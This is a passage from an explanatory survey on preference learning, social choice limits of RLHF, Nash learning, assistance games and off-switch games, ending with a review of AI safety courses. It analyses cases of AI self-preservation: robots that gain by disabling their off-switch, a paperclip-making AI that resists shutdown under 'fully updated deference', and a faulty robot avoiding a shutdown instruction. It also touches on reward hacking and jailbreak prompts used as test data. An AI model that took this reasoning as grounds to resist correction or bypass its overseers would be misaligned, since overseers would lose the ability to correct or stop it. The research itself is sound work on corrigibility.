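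They also used pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. A second version of the method, which represents each response's utility as a probability distribution over a fixed set of values, reduced this to 13% when it ranked responses by the first percentile of that distribution. Without this cautious ranking the rate was 32%, so the improvement came from the ranking. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the first percentile gives a small group something close to a veto, which is more appropriate for dangerous instructions than for matters of taste.

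### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

To fit the data, each of the three reward gaps would have to equal the log-odds, ln 2. The gaps would then add up to 3 ln 2 = 2.08. But for any reward function,

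[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

So no reward fits, no matter how many comparisons people make. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison it is in.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not specific to any one method. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) brings the theorem to preference learning. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

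- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always decides the result.

The fourth condition fails for a Bradley–Terry fit that gives each response its own reward and adds a small penalty to keep the rewards finite. This is why removing C reversed the order of A and B.

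The same weakness makes the fit sensitive to paraphrases. In the cycle, all three responses tie. If a reworded copy of B is added, and everyone considers it exactly as good as B, A has two opponents that it usually beats. Its expected wins rise to 1.67, compared with 1.5 for each version of B and 1.33 for C, so A comes first although nobody's opinion has changed. This is a practical problem because language models often produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues, which weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. The two versions of B then share one weight, and the tie returns. To use this correction, the designer has to decide how to measure the distance between responses.

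### What better features can and cannot fix

A reward model scores a response through its features, so two responses with the same features always receive the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out how this interacts with cycles. Let p be the share of people who prefer one response to another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart. The amount by which a reward's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss is exactly

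average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(reward gap)).

The first term, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, arises because a single reward fails to reproduce the preferences between responses that are still treated as different.

In the cycle, suppose A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C. B beats one of them a third of the time and the other two thirds of the time, so p̃ is 1/2. Three equal rewards reproduce this exactly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, so its embedding loss is zero. But no rewards can reproduce the full cycle, so the entire loss moves to the agreement cost, which is now 0.057.

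Dong and colleagues tested this on artificial data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot replies. As the number of feature dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They take this as evidence that richer features can do harm.

If the richer features keep every distinction the old ones made, a perfectly fitted reward can ignore the additions, so its total loss cannot go up. Any minimum at an intermediate level of richness must therefore have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or limits on the size of the rewards. The decomposition still establishes that better features cannot remove the loss that cycles cause. Dong and colleagues extend it to direct preference optimisation and show that training the features and the reward together does not guarantee that either term falls.

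### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

If everyone prefers B to C, B does at least as well as C against every other response. A Bradley–Terry fit with a separate reward for each response therefore ranks B above C. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that this guarantee disappears when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features. In their model, each annotator's preferences also come from a weighted sum of the same features. They consider two axioms:

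- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, the learned reward ranks it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a weighted sum of the features can produce it, the learned reward produces it.

Even with unrestricted rewards, the 60–40 example violates the second axiom, because the majority's ranking is A, B, C. If rewards are weighted sums, both axioms can fail at once. Suppose two thirds of people judge responses by detail plus clarity. The remaining third want as little detail as possible and don't care about clarity. Developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair among A, B and C.

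| Response | Detail | Clarity | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1.40 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.37 |

Every pair among A, B and C splits people two to one, so by symmetry the best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced. A, B and C are evenly spaced in detail, so detail gets a weight of 0.47 and clarity gets a weight of exactly zero, even though nobody dislikes clarity. D is slightly clearer and slightly less detailed than C. Everyone prefers D to C, but C gets the higher reward.

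In this example nobody compared C with D. Ge and colleagues avoid such missing comparisons in their proof by adding a near-copy of each original response and including all the comparisons. If the copies are close enough, they barely change the weights. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and other common convex losses.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the reward model's weights. When people disagree, a large reward gap in either direction incurs a heavy loss from one side, so the weights must stay small. Large and frequent differences between responses have the most influence on how those weights are set, and a small difference that everyone agrees on can be overridden. Hollender and Kraiczy also let the voters be written principles instead of people. A response could then be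 less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. Unanimity is more likely among three principles than among thousands of annotators.

### Repairs

Ge and colleagues proposed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It builds a ranking from the top down. At each position, it chooses the response that wins the most majority votes, considering only responses that keep the ranking achievable by some weighted sum that doesn't overrule a unanimous preference. Using this rule means giving up the usual method of training by minimising a loss.

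*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) proposed adding a separate correction, called slack, to each response's reward. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous and majority preference by a fixed margin. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method first drops enough of them to break it, but never a unanimous one. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. No weight on that feature can rank the middle response first, but with a weight of 1, adding a slack just above 1 to its reward puts it first. The detail-and-clarity example needs no slack if the margin is small, because equal weights satisfy both axioms.

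Responses that nobody has compared have no slack, so only the weighted sum can score new responses. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty for each preference that the weighted sum gets wrong. On a dataset of human judgements about deliberation, this version reduced violations of the axioms by 16% compared with a linear Bradley–Terry reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy look for a fix that keeps the usual training method. Making the reward more flexible is not enough, because Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two, and suitably bounded parameters. Changing the data works better. If the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, then under some further assumptions a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality,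 even for pairs that nobody compared, though majority consistency can still fail. The result is a reason to study how developers choose comparisons, but they can't yet apply it directly because real responses will not be spread so evenly.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Another approach is to train a policy on the preferences directly, without fitting a reward. Nash learning from human feedback uses a model of P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a random person prefers y to y′. One policy's chance of beating another is

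P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′),

and the method looks for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible.

Let M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y) be the margin of y over y′. Consider a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the average margin of their policy over the other's. Swapping the policies flips the sign of the margin, so the game is symmetric and zero-sum. Every policy has an average margin of 0 against itself, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees at least 0, which means no other policy beats it on average. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery.

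In the cycle, each response beats the next by a margin of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A policy π has these average margins:

- against always answering A: (π(C) − π(B))/3
- against always answering B: (π(A) − π(C))/3
- against always answering C: (π(B) − π(A))/3

For the Nash policy, all three must be at least 0. They add up to 0, so each must equal 0, and the policy answers A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. The fitted reward is the same for A, B and C, so without a KL penalty, a policy that always answers A would score as well as the Nash policy, even though two thirds of people prefer C to A.

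Adding a duplicate of B doesn't change the Nash policy's probabilities for the other responses, because the two versions of B split its probability of one third. In the 60–40 example, A beats every other response, so the Nash policy always answers A. For language models, developers approximate the Nash policy by training a policy against versions of itself, with a KL penalty for both players.

### How much average utility can be lost

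Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the methods by their "distortion". This is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the utility they could have had. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses y over y′ with probability σ(λ(u(y) − u(y′))). (Gölz and colleagues write β for λ.) Define

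D = (λ/2) × (1 + e^(−λ))/(1 − e^(−λ)).

For λ = 5, D is 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933 ≈ 2.53.

| Method | Worst-case distortion | At λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D if there are many responses | At least 2.53 |
| Nash learning, with or without a KL limit | At most D | At most 2.53 |
| RLHF without a KL limit | More than D, at most D² | Between 2.53 and 6.42 |
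| RLHF with a KL limit | Can grow exponentially with λ | – |

The lower bound comes from a population whose comparisons contain no information about which response is best. Suppose 2.5% of people assign a utility of 1 to one special response and 0 to all others. Everyone else assigns 0 to the special response and 0.01 to each of the others. With λ = 5, the minority almost always chooses the special response, while the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, so each response wins half of its comparisons overall. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, and the others have about 0.01. A method that uses only these comparisons cannot find the special response among many, so it loses a factor of about 2.5 in average utility.

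The proof for Nash learning is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(λ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (λ/4)u − (σ(λ) − 1/2)v.

At λ = 5 the right side is 1.25u − 0.493v. Let u be the utility of a response from the Nash policy and v the utility of a response from the policy with the highest average utility, and average both sides over people and responses. The Nash policy does not lose on average, so the averaged left side is at least 0. Its average utility is therefore at least 0.493/1.25 of the best, so the distortion is at most 2.53.

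RLHF does worse with a KL limit because the reward can depend on comparisons with responses the policy rarely gives. In the 60–40 example, suppose the reference policy almost never answers C. The KL limit then leaves a choice between A and B, but the comparisons with C still put B first. Gölz and colleagues build a more extreme case in which the wrong choice loses nearly all the achievable utility. Their case relies on training data very different from the reference policy's responses, and they leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF.

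These results assume that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same λ, that data are unlimited, and that the policy can choose any probabilities for each prompt separately. They are also worst cases, and the loss depends strongly on λ. At λ = 1, D is only 1.08, because people's mistakes indicate how strongly they feel. As λ grows, people choose more consistently and that information disappears.

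More information about each person can reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can, under certain conditions, reveal the whole mix of preferences in a population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the policy depend on the user's groups. With one comparison per person, its method approaches the bound D for every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

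### Is average utility the right target?

Using distortion assumes that average utility is the goal, and many people would reject that assumption. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a designer who multiplies utilities instead of adding them prefers the first response, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. One comparison per person cannot support such a choice, since an indifferent population and one split between two strong opinions produce the same 50–50 result. Averaging also requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and it gives the most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a Pell Grant example to show the benefit of counting strong preferences, but they warn that catering to such preferences could also be dangerous.

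In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for proportionality, meaning that each response's probability should reflect the share of people who rank it first. They object that if 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, both RLHF and Nash learning always answer A. This criticism is strongest when there is no KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the RLHF policy in this example answers A exactly 51% of the time.

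Pairwise comparisons do not always reveal what share of people favours each response. Suppose half of people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and the favourites are A and C. If the rankings are instead B, A, C and C, A, B, the splits are the same, but the favourites are B and C. Kim and colleagues' method works out which shares are consistent with the comparisons, then chooses a policy that guarantees each group at least a certain fraction of its share.

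### Several rewards instead of one

A designer can also use several rewards instead of one. In the cycle, three reward functions that give A, B and C the values (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) reproduce the data exactly if each describes a third of the population. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group annotators and fit a reward to each group. They also describe a method that finds a small set of rewards matching the overall comparisons without grouping annotators. A system can then show several answers, pick the one that suits the user, or choose a reward at random each time.

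A further step is to learn a separate reward for each user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues developed an early method for this in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), arguing that averaging over different people produces inaccurate rewards for subgroups. Personalisation would solve the Pell Grant problem, since low-income students could read about the grant and others could skip it. Halpern and colleagues point out that it can also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. It also doesn't help when one decision has to apply to everyone, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse.

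### Elections without a list of candidates

Voting theory usually starts with a fixed list of candidates that every voter can rank. A chatbot has practically unlimited possible responses, and people compare only a few of them. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model must generalise to new responses, new prompts and new people, and that a reward with good properties need not produce a policy that shares them. The Borda count depends on which responses the developers happened to sample as well as on what people want, as the examples with C and the paraphrase showed.

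An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, go further and argue that classical voting theory is a poor match for systems of this scale. Its guarantees cover every possible set of preferences, so they can rule out methods that would work well on realistic data. The guarantees can also fail badly when the data change or people answer strategically. An and Du still consider the axioms useful as terms in a loss function and as tests for a trained system. Pareto optimality works well as a test because it needs no agreement about how to settle disputes. A developer can collect pairs of responses to new prompts that all annotators rank the same way, and count how often the reward model reverses their ranking.

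## Keeping the objective uncertain: assistance games and the off-switch

Most of the methods described so far infer an objective from data and then train a policy on it as if it were final. The alternative is to leave the reward unknown and make learning it part of the system's task.

### One reward, two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now usually call an assistance game, a Markov decision process in which a human and a robot both act. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions and the parameter θ describes what the human wants. Both know the probability distribution from which θ is drawn, but only the human sees its value, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

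In an assistance game, the robot's goal is to maximise the human's reward, not to adopt that reward as its own. For example, a person's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee. The robot would try to get coffee for the person, whereas a robot that adopted the person's reward would try to get coffee for itself.

### Why the human should teach

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with an example that this can be a poor way to teach. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.49.

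| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A person working alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, and would make 90 more. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. This is worthwhile when 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 0.446 and 0.554. A robot that expects such teaching responds in the same way, so neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

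The researchers also simulated a robot that watches someone steer through a grid and then navigates it alone. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who chose an informative path visited other good areas as well. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot had lower regret after the informative demonstrations.

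*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational demonstrator can leave a robot uncertain about the goal. Suppose one goal has a single best action, and a second goal has two equally good actions, one of which is the same action. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the shared action, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first goal only to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 67%. If people with the second goal always chose the action that only their goal favours, one observation would identify the goal.

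### The off-switch game

In the section on mistakes, a robot with muddy wheels learned from its owner's decision to switch it off. But a robot might also be able to disable its switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when it would have a reason to. The robot is considering an action with value U to the human, and it has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U;
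- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch.

Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A human who knows U allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so deferring has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The robot should therefore defer, even though the action is probably good.

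The general inequality is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring to a rational human, and the right side is the value of the better of acting and switching off. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. It is strict whenever U has some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative. It is an instance of the standard theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off, where the information is the human's decision. If the switch were instead operated by a random event unrelated to U, such as lightning, deferring would yield only some fraction of E[U], which never exceeds the better of the other two options.

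People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whichever kind of action it is, deferring yields

0.8(1 − ε) − 0.4ε = 0.8 − 1.2ε.

The value of deferring falls to 0.4 at ε = 1/3, and for larger ε the robot does better by acting. Under Boltzmann rationality, which makes more serious mistakes less likely, deferring is worth 0.54 at λ = 1 and 0.39 at λ = 0.5.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

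s² × (average slope of the human's approval curve) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot).

The approval curve gives the probability that the human allows the action at each value of U. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decision depends strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. A robot that is certain of U therefore has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. This is sometimes the right behaviour. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's utilities with a learned model. When the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if the model represents uncertainty.

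Designers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then ignore what it has learned about its users. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers often do write down a reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat it as evidence about the intended reward, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that the designer is Boltzmann-rational:

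P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(λ × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment).

Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, then sends it somewhere that also has lava, which her written reward omits. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so she is equally likely to write the same reward in either case. The probabilities the robot assigns to these two possibilities therefore don't change relative to each other, however carefully Alice tuned the reward for grass.

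The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a short route through lava has a return of 8 if lava is harmless and −2 if it isn't, a longer route around it has a return of 6, and the robot thinks lava is 90% likely to be harmless. The short route has the higher average return, 7. In the off-switch game, averaging was enough to make the robot cautious because it could still learn from the human. When the robot can't learn anything more, maximising the average return is the same as treating the average reward as certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case over a sample of plausible rewards, which here is the long one.

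They tested the method in simulation, with lava on the test maps but not on the training maps. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while a robot using the new method reliably avoided it when each terrain had a separate feature. The method also worked when the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and nothing that identified lava. Results were worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could misclassify lava as the target. The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking, in which two sensors agreed during training but not afterwards. The robot headed for a target that both sensors detected.

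The main drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The method also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates the robot considers, and that designers' errors are random, not systematic.

### After the robot has learned enough

*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges an important limitation: the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose that in the numerical example the robot could disable its switch, find out U some other way at a loss of c in utility, and then decide for itself. This would yield 0.8 − c, compared with 0.8 − 1.2ε for deferring, so the robot defers only if c is at least 1.2ε. With an error rate of 10%, it would disable the switch if finding out U lost it less than 0.12.

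Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into an objection called "fully updated deference". The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has badly misunderstood its task and intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Although the AI doesn't know the colour, it can do better by its own standard if it resists being switched off, finds out the colour and then makes the paperclips than if it lets people take over. People need the switch only if learning leads a system to a wrong objective, but such a system eventually stops deferring, and it may resist earlier because it can foresee this.

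Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original papers, replied that the system starts from a weak prior, converges gradually and would let people switch it off for the reasons given in those papers. He also argued that a method for learning human values is much easier to get right than a list of the values, just as writing a square-root algorithm is easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a method is progress towards a system that needs no correction, but not towards one that accepts correction. If the learning rule is wrong, he wrote, "it's never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down".

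Both arguments are consistent with the inequality. A robot has a reason to defer as long as people's decisions contain information that it can't get more easily elsewhere. New situations may keep providing this information for a long time. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that observation alone cannot correct a wrong assumption about how behaviour reflects values, so a system can run out of useful evidence while it is still wrong. The argument for deference is therefore strongest early in learning, and in the long run it depends on the prior and the assumed behavioural model.

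### When the prior is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can remove the guarantee from the start. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, which is 2 or 54. The risky action then looks better whatever θ is, so nothing the human says about θ can change the robot's choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 lowers the average outcome by 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so the average is negative.

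Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better than stopping. If programmers hard-code obedience to the instruction, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot then scores 1 and a faulty one scores 0, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty robot will avoid the place where it receives the instruction if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots stop too. A shutdown reward exactly equal to what the robot expected from continuing works only if avoiding the instruction reduces the robot's reward, because the robot will avoid it for even a tiny benefit.

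Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, rather than on a correct prior and reward model. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks an assistance game could describe such a system, so the objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the original game's assumption that the human knows at least as much as the robot. In its main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

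| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, where it averages +2, for an overall average of 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking, which averages +1, and to defer on modern code, which the human then allows only on version 2.0. This policy averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, so the assistant should sometimes act without asking the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

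Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and that never deferring is optimal if the assistant knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, an assistant that always deferred stops deferring for one type of code when the human learns the full version number instead of just its first digit, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

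Communication has similar effects. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again and yields (3 + 5)/4 = 2 in the table. But a channel that can carry only a few different messages can make the assistant defer less. These results assume that there is a single decision, that consulting the human does not itself lower the payoff, and that the human never makes mistakes. In these examples, bypassing the human raises the human's payoff because the assistant has the right payoffs, an assumption that Carey questions.

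In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a goal in its own right instead of relying on uncertainty. The system has separate utilities for deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and its task, weighted so that no gain on a less important one can make up for a loss on a more important one. Nayebi proves that such a system accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game. In the file example, the assistant gives up the extra 0.75 it could gain by acting alone.

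### Solving the games

The only things the robot needs to keep track of are the current state and its probabilities for θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the two-player problem into a planning problem for one decision-maker who can't see θ. The planning problem is far easier to solve than a general cooperative game with private information, but it is still hard. The reduction also assumes that the players can agree on their policies beforehand, which real users won't do.

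Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play a one-step game many times while the human's preference changes. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions per player, there are 5¹⁵ ≈ 30 billion pairs of policies. The researchers give efficient algorithms for both players that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

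The proof treats a pair of policies as a menu. For each human action, the menu lists the assistant's response, and the human picks the best entry for the current preference. Each new entry adds less when the menu is longer, and these diminishing returns make the problem manageable. The 63% is a worst-case figure, and typical games may be easier. However, the assistant sees the reward after every round and the human follows a prescribed algorithm, and developers cannot count on either condition.

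### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

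The assistant trained with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm common in RLHF, did badly. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the person's next action and the finished house, giving probabilities for the type of block at each of 1,100 locations. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The table shows results with a simulated human and houses that were not in the training data.

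| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of proximal policy optimisation | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also needs a realistic model of people. Simulated humans trained only to maximise reward built much faster than real ones, while those trained only to imitate people built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with planning, and with it AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions the human took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced it only to 241.

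Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. The players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built some walls too high and a player broke one extra block, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, in isolation. The experiment shows that large assistance games can be solved in practice. It doesn't test the objections about wrong priors, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses and the reward was correct.

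Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a chatbot this way, though they have not tried it. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the chatbot would try to help over several messages, and another model, given the task, would judge the result. The chatbot would have a reason to ask questions and little to gain from fooling the user. For coding, the reward could come from tests the user can't see, so the chatbot would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. The judge's verdict or the test results would still be a proxy for what real users want.

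## What a mathematics course for AI safety would need to teach

Most of the results in the earlier sections need only undergraduate mathematics, but they draw on several branches of it that few courses bring together. Courses on AI alignment are also new. Roger Grosse taught one at the University of Toronto in early 2024, and wrote in *About This Course* that, as far as Grosse knew, it was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course.

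### What existing courses cover

Grosse spent roughly the first half of the course on idealised systems such as perfect planners, because their behaviour can often be described precisely. The second half covered practical methods for language models, including RLHF and the use of social choice theory to combine different people's preferences.

The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, began in September 2026. Its third week covers pretraining, instruction tuning, reward modelling, RLHF, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning for reasoning in three hours. Utility theory comes in week 10, along with power-seeking and corrigibility, so students learn to fit a reward seven weeks before they study when a reward can represent someone's preferences.

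The Iliad Intensive is a full-time programme in London for people with a strong mathematical background. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* describes a four-week course with one module a day. In April 2026, one day on reward learning theory covered a proof that RLHF finds the right objective if people are Boltzmann-rational, the ways real people depart from Boltzmann rationality, and assistance games. A day on reinforcement learning included proofs that standard algorithms converge. Half of another day covered the axioms under which preferences amount to maximising a utility, an expected utility or a discounted reward.

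The lectures in Boaz Barak's *AI Safety* course at Harvard in autumn 2025 included one on training language models, one on scheming and reward hacking, and one on model specifications, where objectives are written as rules. For the training lecture, students trained a policy to choose which of 10,000 famous names should follow "You are" at the start of a prompt. The policy had a separate logit for each name. Razin and colleagues proved that training this kind of policy can be very slow even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

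Two courses give objectives much more time. Scott Niekum's *AI Alignment*, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in spring 2026, had 13 consecutive sessions on them, from reward hacking to reward design. Three of these covered kinds of inverse reinforcement learning, and one covered performance guarantees for RLHF. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, in autumn 2026, is entirely about learning from choices. It starts with the Bradley–Terry model and goes on to experimental design, assistance games, bounded rationality and voting.

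| Course | Teaching time | Time on objectives | Not among the listed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields Institute | 10 weeks of 3 hours, then projects | Parts of 2 weeks | Identifiability, overoptimisation, social choice |
| Iliad Intensive | 20 days of about 6.5 hours | About 2.5 days | Overoptimisation, social choice |
| Harvard | 13 lectures | 2 or 3 lectures | Preference axioms, social choice |
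| UMass | 24 sessions of 75 minutes, then projects | 13 sessions | Preference axioms, social choice |
| Stanford | 18 sessions of 80 minutes | All | Reward hacking, reward shaping |

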